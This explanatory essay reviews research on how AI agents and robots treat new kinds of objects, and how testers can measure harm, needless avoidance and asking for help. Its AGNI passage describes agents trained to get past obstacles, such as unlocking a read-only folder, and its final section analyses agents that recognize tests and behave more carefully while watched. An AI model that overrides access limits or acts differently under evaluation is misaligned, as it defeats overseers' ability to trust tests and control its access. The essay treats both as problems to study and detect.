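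The coin was also a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. To form candidates about a tortoise, ACE would need pictures of rooms with tortoises in them, and those rooms might differ from the training rooms in many other ways, such as lighting. The person's choice is useful only if one of the candidates is acceptable. If one rewards boxing a live tortoise and the other rewards shoving it, the family can only pick the less harmful one.

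### Learning a way past an obstacle

Some agents go on learning after deployment. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) presents a neurosymbolic method, which uses both a planner that works with named kinds and relations and a neural network that learns by practice. The paper tests the method on a grid modeled on Minecraft, where the agent has to make a pogo stick from wood and rubber. The planner has a description of what each action requires and should achieve, so it can list the steps: break trees, make planks and sticks, make a tap, draw rubber from a tree and assemble the parts.

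Then a new kind of tree appears, and rubber now comes only from that tree. The agent follows its old plan until it tries to draw rubber and gets none. Whenever an action doesn't have its expected effect, the program treats it as a failure and looks for a stored skill to replace that action. If there isn't one, the agent has to learn one. The rubber tree joins the planner's list of kinds, and two new actions, placing a tap and approaching a rubber tree, join its list of actions. The environment supplies all three, so the agent doesn't have to identify them.

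The agent now practices, with a reward that the program writes for this purpose:

- 1,000 for achieving what the failed action, or a suitable later one, was meant to achieve, if the planner can still reach the goal from there
- −350 for achieving it in a way that puts the goal out of reach, for example by wasting materials
- −1 for any other step

To save time, the planner sometimes takes the agent to the new tree at the start of an attempt, and the agent tries the new actions and the failed one more often than others. It learns to stand one block away from the tree, place the tap next to it and draw the rubber. The planner could not have found this solution alone, because it has no term for standing one block away. The agent stores the new skill and returns to its original plan. When it later fails to break the rubber tree for wood, it repeats this process.

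The agent took about 28,500 steps on average to learn to handle the rubber tree, after which it succeeded in 95% of tests. Two agents that only continued training an existing network never learned. Directing practice towards the new things didn't always help, though. When trees had to be scraped for planks, undirected practice took about 1,700 steps and led to 96% success, while the method that worked best on the rubber tree took 6,800 steps and reached 86%.

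Goel and colleagues list two limitations that matter for the tortoise: the goal never changes, and learning starts only when a plan fails. If the tortoise slides aside when the robot shoves it, the plan succeeds and the robot learns nothing. If the tortoise is too heavy to shove, the planner would send the robot to it to try out actions on it. Injuring the tortoise would not incur the only large penalty, which is for putting the goal out of reach, because the robot could still put the toy in the box. Practice on this scale would also have to take place in a simulator, because at 0.1 per step, 28,500 steps would lose the robot 2,850, the reward for boxing 1,425 toys.

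A teacher can replace much of this trial and error. The agent in *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026) asks for a definition, a labeled example or a demonstration when its goal involves something it doesn't know, and adds the answer to its knowledge. The teacher can also interrupt, and the agent then explains what it was about to do and corrects its knowledge. Because the agent asks only about what its goal requires, a tidying robot built this way might learn that the tortoise matters only if the teacher interrupts it.

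### Testing guesses about the world

A robot can also use a language model to guess what it doesn't know and then check the guess. In HUME, the method Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, the robot starts with an incomplete map of the home and definitions of its actions. A language model compares these with the instruction and guesses what is missing, such as that a plate is in the fridge, that the plate is orange, or that a certain button turns on the kitchen light. It also proposes how the robot can check each guess.

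Each hypothesis is true, false or unknown. The planner adds a large penalty to any action that relies on an unknown one, so the robot usually checks a guess before acting on it. If the guess is wrong, the language model suggests another and the robot makes a new plan. In one demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds. It guessed that each press of a button would add 10 seconds, saw that a press added only 5, and corrected its plan.

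Planners that checked their guesses did better than planners that treated them as facts, both in simulated homes and in a real home with five tasks and three attempts at each. Xiao and colleagues retried failed movements and sometimes reset the scene by hand, so the real-world results measure planning more than the robot's overall reliability.

HUME would not check whether the tortoise matters, because it can only deal with a missing concept if the instruction mentions it. A designer could work within this limit by writing "put the toy in the box without hurting anything alive". The robot would then need to know which things are alive, and could form and check a hypothesis about the tortoise. Pressing a microwave button to see what happens is harmless, but some checks would themselves do harm, such as shoving a tortoise to see whether it minds. The planner also assumes that its checks will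 succeed and deals with failures afterwards, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge can make it too optimistic when there are risks.

### Reading a description of each object

An agent can learn from a written description how to treat an object as well as how the object behaves. In *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, Nguyen and Lee (2025) tested this in a game where the agent collects a message, delivers it and avoids an enemy. A short manual describes each character in one sentence, such as "the ferry chasing you is an enemy". The characters' roles change from game to game, so the agent has to read the manual to know which to approach.

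The program LED-WM matches each character with a sentence by the character's symbol and movement. To detect chasing, for example, it takes the dot product of the direction from the agent to the character and the character's direction of movement, which is positive if the character is moving away and negative if it is approaching. The program adds the meaning of the matching sentence to the character's square on the grid, and a world model uses the updated grid to predict what will happen and what will earn a reward. The agent learns its policy from those predictions.

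LED-WM won every game in the easiest stage. In games with more complicated movement, it won 96.6% when the characters moved in the same combination as in training (one chasing, one fleeing and one still) but only 51.6% when the combination was new. An earlier method won 76% of the games with new combinations. Nguyen and Lee suspect the earlier method did better because it was designed to ignore accidental patterns in training, such as a dog always being the goal. In the hardest stage, which had five characters, LED-WM won 35% of games.

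These tests used only familiar characters, though sometimes with new roles or descriptions. LED-WM learns a separate code for each symbol, so a tortoise that never appeared in training would have an untrained code, and the program would have to match it with a sentence mainly by how it moved. Someone would also have to write "the thing that walks slowly is not to be pushed" before the robot met the tortoise.

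The world model lets the agent practice without touching any actual objects. Nguyen and Lee used it to simulate games from a new manual and trained the policy on them. In the hardest stage, this raised the average score from −0.11 to −0.01, a small gain compared with the easiest stage's average score of 1.5.

### Practice in altered environments

Designers can also change the environment during training so that the agent gets used to surprises. AGNI is an automated system that can produce altered computer tasks in large numbers, including those Singh and colleagues used to study how models diagnose changes. A language model first solves an ordinary task several times, and another model uses the solutions to propose changes to the task that would make those solutions fail. AGNI then builds the altered task and writes a new solution for it.

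The instruction and the program that grades the result stay the same. AGNI keeps an altered task only if the old solution now fails, the new one passes, and the first model solves the task at least once. It discards the task if any attempt cheats the grader or succeeds without adapting to the change. These checks rule out changes that make no difference or make the task impossible.

Across seven models, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. A model's success rate on the ordinary tasks poorly predicted how well it coped. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 89.4% to 74.2%.

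Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on equal numbers of tasks in each condition:

| Training | Success on ordinary tasks | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half altered, based on different tasks from the ordinary half | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Half altered, based on the same tasks as the ordinary half | 59.8% | 29.5% |
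| As above, with the model labeling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

The test tasks were all new to the model. The labels in the last row were "execute", "inspect", "diagnose", "revise" and "verify". Singh and colleagues also tried adding rewards for useful patterns of these labels to the reward for success. Two of these process rewards raised success on altered tasks only slightly, to 38.0% and 38.8%, and another, meant to encourage exploration after a diagnosis, lowered it to 25.1%.

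Training on altered tasks clearly helped, but so did a better training method, ECHO. After training with ECHO on ordinary tasks alone, the model scored 26.3% on altered tasks, close to what the original method achieved by training on altered tasks. Its score on ordinary tasks also rose, to 68.7%, so the gap between the two remained large.

This training teaches an agent to reach its old goal despite a change, which may be the wrong lesson for a robot that meets a tortoise. For example, if a folder has become read-only, Singh and colleagues count restoring write access and finishing the task as a successful adaptation. But in a real office, someone may have locked the folder for a reason. Because the grader checks only the result, an agent can learn to get past new obstacles without considering why they are there. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by harmful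 means, and suggest that similar environments could test whether agents respect limits on access.

### Training for restraint

To teach restraint, a designer would have to vary how much the new things matter. Suppose each training episode puts an object of a newly invented kind on the tidying robot's 6-step route. Shoving it does 10 points of harm with probability q and no harm otherwise, and the robot can't tell which from the object's appearance. The robot can shove the object, take the 10-step detour, or ask a simulated person and wait one step for a correct answer. Its final score includes the hidden harm. Each kind appears in only one episode, so the robot can't memorize which kinds matter and has to learn a general way of treating unfamiliar things.

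If the robot can't ask, its best policy is to shove every new object when fewer than 4% of the training kinds are harmful, and to go around every one when more than 4% are. The planner that averages its candidate rewards has the same threshold. That planner's designer chose the probability of harm explicitly, but here the mix of training objects sets it, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Asking first scores 1.4 − 0.4q on average, as in the earlier calculation, minus 0.1 for the step of waiting:

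| Share of harmful kinds in training | Shove | Detour | Ask first | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.30 | shove |
| 3% | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.29 | ask |
| 10% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.26 | ask |
| 80% | −6.60 | 1.00 | 0.98 | detour |

Asking is best when the share of harmful kinds is between about 1% and 75%. A robot that has learned to ask is also much less affected when this share differs between training and real life. If a robot that can't ask trains with 1% harmful kinds and then works in a house with 10%, it shoves everything and averages 0.4, when it could have averaged 1.0. If it trains with 10% and works in a house with 1%, it takes every detour and averages 1.0, when it could have averaged 1.3. A robot that asks averages about 1.3 in either house. A designer who is unsure of the right share and can't let the robot ask should include too many harmful kinds in training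 rather than too few.

A robot that went around every receipt would be a nuisance, so a better design would make appearance a partial guide to which kinds are harmful. If harmful kinds were common among things that look alive and rare among scraps of paper, the robot could learn to treat the two differently. But this would bring back the problem from CoinRun. If every harmful kind in training had visible eyes, the robot might learn to protect things with eyes. It would then go around a teddy bear and shove a tortoise that had pulled its head into its shell. The experiments of Langosco and colleagues suggest that training should include some kinds that break the pattern, such as harmful ones without eyes.

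The designer should also be careful about letting the same kind of object appear several times in an episode. If the robot can see the damage it does, it can shove the first one, instead of asking, to find out whether the rest are harmful. When fewer than about 1% of kinds are harmful, shoving the first one scores better on average than asking, so training would teach the robot to experiment on whatever it met.

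### Evidence for parts of the design

Several studies have trained agents to ask questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewarded models for asking about real gaps in their instructions, with a safeguard against models that never ask. On new tasks, the trained models asked fewer unnecessary questions, missed fewer necessary ones, and solved more tasks. A model trained only on database queries asked better questions in software engineering, and vice versa. This suggests that models can learn a general sense of when to ask, although both kinds of task involve code.

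When an agent can't tell from its surroundings what its user wants, more training can't replace asking. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025), an agent in a simulated home had to work out which of several similar objects its user wanted moved. An agent trained without being able to ask did about as well as a program that picked one of the objects at random. An agent that could ask did much better, including in homes it had not seen before.

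Other work focuses on what an agent should ask about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that carries a mug of coffee and asks about whatever its reward leaves open, such as how far to stay from a laptop. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether agents ask about hidden facts that would change their plans. It pairs these facts with "twins", which have the same form but concern a different object and don't affect the plan. A designer could add twins to restraint training by putting another new object behind the sofa, out of the robot's way. A robot that asked about everything would then score worse than one that asked only about objects in its way.

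Training can also reward restraint directly. OpenAI, for example, rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving a user's edits in place, but the designers had already identified user edits as a kind of change the agent would meet. AGNI's changes are hidden from the agent and vary from task to task, but they never alter what the agent should value. None of these studies combines new kinds of object, hidden values, the option to ask and a penalty for harming something the instruction doesn't mention.

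The simulated person in such training should also sometimes fail to answer. Otherwise the robot would learn that asking always works and would keep asking in an empty house, losing 0.1 each time for the step the question takes before it took the detour. When 10% of new kinds are harmful, a correct answer improves the robot's average score by 0.36, so a one-step question is worthwhile only if people answer more than about 28% of the time.

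## Testing what an agent does with a new kind of object

A robot's training score measures how often it finished its task in rooms like the ones it practiced in, so it is little evidence of what the robot will do with a new kind of object, such as a tortoise. Researchers in open-world learning, who study agents in worlds that change, have a standard test of how an agent copes with a surprise: they train it in a fixed world, change the world without telling it, and measure what happens next.

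### Changing the world without warning

Much of this work comes from SAIL-ON, the DARPA program that produced the eight categories of novelty. DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as a situation that violates assumptions about agents, their environment or how they interact. DARPA objected that researchers usually invented the surprises for their own systems, so it hired some teams to build test worlds and programs that generate novelties, and other teams to build the agents. The program began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), an article from USC Viterbi, an engineering school that took part.

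In a typical trial, the agent plays a series of ordinary tasks, and from some undisclosed point onwards every task contains the novelty. *NovPhy* (2023), a test world based on the game Angry Birds, measures detection by the share of trials in which the agent raises an alarm only after the change, and by the detection delay. The delay is the number of changed tasks the agent plays, up to and including the one in which it raises the alarm, averaged over the correctly detected trials.

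A single false alarm spoils a whole trial, so the first number depends on how many games come before the change. If a detector raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary games and the change comes in game 50, the detector has only a 61% chance of getting through the first 49 games without one. The delay doesn't count missed novelties, so an agent that immediately notices one novelty in ten and never notices the others gets a delay of 1, the best possible.

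Measuring delay in whole tasks is also too coarse for the tortoise case. A robot that raises its alarm at the end of the first changed task gets a perfect delay score, even though it may already have shoved the tortoise. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead count time steps from when the novelty first becomes observable, which would distinguish an alarm before contact from one after it.

### The drop and the recovery

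Other measures track how well the agent does its task. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses a small grid world with a key and a door. It measures the agent's performance just after the change and after one more episode of practice, the level the agent finally reaches, and the number of steps it takes to get there.

In the NovGrid example, an agent practiced for 500,000 steps opening a door with one of two keys, and then only the other key worked. Its score fell to about 0.05 (a random agent scores 0). It reached 0.22 after one episode and settled at about 0.8, below its old level, after roughly 300,000 more steps. This test changed how familiar objects worked, and none of NovGrid's 11 ready-made novelties adds a new kind of object.

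Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) add new kinds of object in *NovelGym*, using a version of the pogo-stick task that they also used for RAPid-Learn. They train an agent, insert the novelty, let the agent adapt and test it again. The table compares RAPid-Learn, which combines a planner with a learning network, with an agent that only continues training its network. All the agents succeeded every time before the change.

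| New object | Its effect | Initial drop in success (planner, network only) | Steps to adapt (planner, network only) | Final success (planner, network only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | trees now break only with the axe | 69, 100 points | 68,160, 114,240 | 100%, 97% |
| Fence | surrounds the trees | 41, 100 points | 66,400, 701,760 | 95%, 92% |
| Fire | burns on the crafting table until the agent fetches water | 100, 100 points | 252,000, 127,200 | 95%, 96% |
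| Chest | contains every ingredient | not scored, 1 point | not scored, 24,000 | not scored, 98% |

The planner helped most with the fence, while the network alone recovered faster from the fire. With the chest, the agent had nothing to recover from, so it practiced for a fixed 24,000 steps.

RAPid-Learn starts learning only after a failure, so Goel and colleagues did not score it on the chest. The results would also leave out a tortoise that slid aside, because it would not cause a failure.

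### New kinds of object in Monopoly

SAIL-ON also tested agents on the board game Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes the novelty generator, which Kejriwal and Thomas first demonstrated in 2020 and which produces three categories of novelty. A class novelty introduces an unseen kind of object, such as a new type of building alongside houses and hotels. An attribute novelty changes a feature such as a property's color or rent, and a representation novelty rearranges the board. The evaluators used about 45 to 50 novelties, which they kept secret from the teams building the agents.

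Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report the results for their agent, which did best on most measures in one of these evaluations. Each trial was 100 games against three programmed opponents:

| Novelty | Detected (easy, medium, hard) | Games won (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 76% |
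| Class | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Attribute | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Representation | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

The agent kept a record of the values it expected, such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, and updated the record when they changed. That probably explains why it was so much better at detecting attribute novelties, since a new kind of object has no entry in such a record. It noticed hard class novelties slightly more often than easy ones but won less than half as many games with the hard ones, so it evidently could notice a new kind of object without knowing how to respond. The best rival agent won 43% of games with hard class novelties.

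The class category also includes new kinds of action, so these figures are not for new objects alone. The evaluators kept the details secret.

### Changes that add no new kinds

Two more recent studies test how agents respond to change, though neither is mainly about new kinds of object. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) presents HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. Most of the variations make a game simpler by stopping, removing or recoloring things already in it. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars.

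About 130 people each practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried a variation of it. On average, people did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, which held up best among the agents that learn from the raw picture, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the games.

Agents that receive a list of objects instead of a picture were barely affected by changes of color. The best of them lost less than 30% of its performance in 9 of the 15 games. But these agents did much worse on most variations that changed the gameplay, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts too. In Pong, agents of both types track the opponent's paddle to predict where the ball will go. A tidying robot with a perfect list of objects could similarly learn to assume that anything on the carpet will move if pushed.

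Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, tested strategies that cannot learn. They ran 30 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, under 20 changes to the payoffs. They also ran 10 poker strategies under 5 rule changes, such as a reshuffled ranking of hands. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scores of 27 of the 30 strategies changed significantly at the 99% confidence level.

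They measure a strategy's robustness by its average score against all opponents under the new rules. In poker, the most robust player on average was the one that acted at random. Its choices never depended on its cards, so a new ranking of hands couldn't mislead it. It probably also benefited from opponents that folded whenever it bet everything. An agent can therefore score high on robustness by ignoring whatever has changed, as the tidying robot does when it shoves everything in its path.

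### What task scores reward

Suppose a tester applied the NovelGym measures to the tidying robot. The robot would score best by shoving the tortoise aside. Before the tortoise arrives, the robot boxes its toy in 6 steps every time. If it then shoves the tortoise aside, it still boxes every toy in 6 steps, so its performance hasn't dropped and it has nothing to recover from. If it takes the detour, it boxes every toy but needs 4 more steps. If there is no detour and it leaves the toy to protect the tortoise, its success rate falls to zero and never recovers.

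Several of the test worlds require this behavior. In NovelGym, the agent has to break the fence to reach the trees, and it can empty the chest without having to consider who owns it. In NovPhy, the agent passes a level only if it destroys every pig, and the new kind of object is a pig or block in an unfamiliar color. One task can be solved only by rolling a new pink object into a pig. AGNI also keeps the goal and the grader fixed when it changes the environment.

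Caution can even lower an agent's score. One NovGrid novelty makes lava safe to walk on, which may open a shorter route. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* notes that agents cannot observe such a change directly and must experience it. An agent can therefore find the shortcut only by stepping onto lava, which was deadly throughout its training.

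Balloch and colleagues deliberately keep the reward the same before and after the change, and leave changes of goal to future work. This is a sensible way to isolate the ability to adapt, which matters because a useful robot has to keep working when someone moves a chair. But the tests therefore don't assess whether the new object has any value of its own.

A military scenario in SAIL-ON came closer to testing this. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent scores 1 for completing its mission, 0 for failing, and 0.5 if it understands a novelty only well enough to justify calling the mission off. An agent that stops when it meets something unfamiliar can therefore outscore one that carries on and fails. The evaluation also counts friendly casualties.

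Tests that count only harm have the opposite fault, because an agent can pass them by doing nothing. In Lavaland, a robot that never left its starting square would have scored perfectly, and a tidying robot that stayed on its charger would never hurt a tortoise.

### Counting harm and work together

A better test would keep two scores. The robot would receive its usual written reward for toys, steps and vases, while the tester kept a hidden score that also included the value of each new object. The tester would vary four things separately:

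- whether the new kind is harmless to disturb (a receipt), valuable (a stamp album), fragile (a glass ornament) or alive (a tortoise)
- whether it blocks the only route or leaves room for a detour
- whether the robot or its owner could undo the damage
- whether a mentor is there to answer questions

These have to vary separately, or a robot could do well by following a shortcut. For example, if everything that blocked the only route were harmless, a robot that shoved whatever it couldn't get around would look considerate.

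The tester would then report four results side by side: objects harmed, needless avoidance, questions asked and toys boxed. Needless avoidance means going around a harmless object or giving up on the toy because of one.

Suppose the tidying robot faces 100 rooms, each with a different new kind of object on the 6-step route. Shoving the object does 10 points of permanent harm in 10 of the rooms and none in the other 90. Half of the rooms in each group have a 10-step detour. Every room has a mentor who answers questions correctly, and each question takes one step. The last robot in the table asks only about the 30 objects that look delicate or alive, which include 9 of the 10 that are harmful to shove. The one it misses is in a room with a detour.

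| Robot | Objects harmed | Needless avoidance | Questions | Toys boxed | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoves everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Never moves | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Avoids everything | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Asks about everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 1.21 |
| Asks about 30 objects | 1 | 0 | 30 | 95 | 1.18 |

The first robot would score highest on a test that counted only toys. If the test counted only harm, the robot that never moves and the one that asks about everything would both get perfect scores.

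The average hidden score is a better guide, but it should not replace the other columns. The last two robots have almost the same average, even though one asks 70 fewer questions but harms something. Some households might accept that if the object were an ornament, but very few would if it were their tortoise.

Testing in rooms without a mentor matters just as much, because it can separate two versions of a robot that would be identical in the table above. Suppose the robot that asks about everything works in the same 100 rooms with no mentor, and waits one step for an answer to each question. If it treats silence as a refusal, it harms nothing and averages 0.40. If it treats silence as permission, it harms all 10 objects and averages 0.30.

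The tester should also inspect the object some time after the robot has finished, because a tortoise shut away from its water looks fine at first. Repeating the test in each room without the object would show how much of the robot's behavior was a reaction to the object and how much was ordinary clumsiness.

### How many new kinds a test needs

Suppose the robot would harm a fraction p of the new kinds it might meet. If the tester draws n kinds independently, the chance that the robot harms none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

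p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

With no failures across 300 kinds, the bound is 0.99%. A single failure raises it to about 1.6%, and the tester would then need to test about 473 kinds in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

Three hundred episodes with one new kind provide much less evidence. If the robot boxes its toy 300 times without touching a tortoise, the tester has learned a lot about how the robot treats tortoises in rooms like those. But the tester has drawn only one new kind, so n is 1 and the bound on p is 95%. The robot might have avoided the tortoises only because it learned to avoid anything with a shell.

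Existing tests are closer to this second case. *NovPhy* has 350 tasks for each template, but they vary the positions of objects and keep the novelty the same. The Monopoly evaluation had more varied novelties, but only some involved new kinds of object. Even a perfect record on 50 independently drawn novelties would leave an upper bound of nearly 6% on the failure rate.

A tester who wants a separate answer for each group of objects needs more kinds to get the same bound. Valuable, fragile and living things can each suffer reversible or permanent damage, which makes six groups, and harmless things are a seventh. If 300 kinds are divided evenly among the seven groups, each has about 43, and seeing no failures among 43 kinds bounds the group's failure rate at about 7%. A bound of 1% for every group would take 2,100 kinds. The tester can reduce the work by reusing each kind in rooms with and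 without a detour or a mentor, since those conditions depend on the room, not the object.

A program could generate thousands of objects, but 300 tortoises in different colors would not be 300 independent draws. The bound also applies only to the population the tester sampled, so a robot that passes with 300 household objects could still do badly in a hospital.

### Kinds the agent has already met

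Whether a kind counts as new also depends on the agent. In NovelGym, something is novel for an agent if the agent has not experienced it and cannot work it out from what it knows. Molineaux and colleagues object that, under a definition like this, two agents face the same novelty only if their past experience is identical.

This is a serious problem for robots that run on pretrained models, whose training data may include thousands of pictures and descriptions of tortoises. Although the written goal doesn't cover the tortoise, a robot that treats it well may only be recalling that people care about pets. That recall is useful in a home, but the good treatment is weak evidence of how the robot would treat an object that nobody has ever described.

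A tester should therefore report familiar and unfamiliar kinds separately. Suppose 270 of the 300 kinds appeared in the model's training data and 30 did not, and the robot harms none of the 300. The bound is then about 1% for the whole set but 9.5% for the unfamiliar kinds.

The safest way to make sure a kind of object is unfamiliar is to invent it. The tester can then decide what the object is worth, but the robot needs some way to find this out, such as a label, a visible sign of fragility or a mentor. Otherwise the test would measure luck. Even an invented object can resemble something in the training data. If it has eyes and legs, for example, the model will probably associate it with animals.

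Invented kinds of object also stop being new once they are public, because later models may train on descriptions of the test. Kejriwal and Thomas kept their evaluation novelties secret but periodically released small sets to help the teams improve. A tester who does the same should drop the released kinds from later evaluations.

### Agents that recognize the test

Kejriwal and Thomas acknowledge that their evaluation relies on teams acting in good faith and not building agents that spot the novelty from incidental cues in the software. Even if a team does not do this deliberately, its agent may learn during training to use cues that nobody intended. In a tidying test, a strange object in the middle of an otherwise bare carpet could be such a cue.

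An agent that recognizes a test might behave more carefully during it than in a home. Suppose a robot harms 10% of new kinds of object when it thinks it is doing ordinary work and none when it thinks someone is testing it. If it recognizes 95% of test rooms, its failure rate in the test is only 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of getting through 300 kinds without a failure. Testing more kinds would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5%.

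The tester can make a test harder for the robot to recognize by mixing sessions that contain new kinds of object among many ordinary ones, using cluttered rooms copied from real homes, and putting some of the new objects where the robot has no reason to go. The tester can also train a simple program to tell test rooms from ordinary ones using the robot's sensor data. If the program succeeds, the robot may be able to tell them apart too. After deployment, the tester can compare the test results with the robot's logs, and should distrust the test if the robot disturbs similar objects more often at home than in the test.

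Invented objects make this harder. The stranger an object is, the more certain the tester can be that no model has seen anything like it, but the easier it will be for the robot to guess that the living room is a test.
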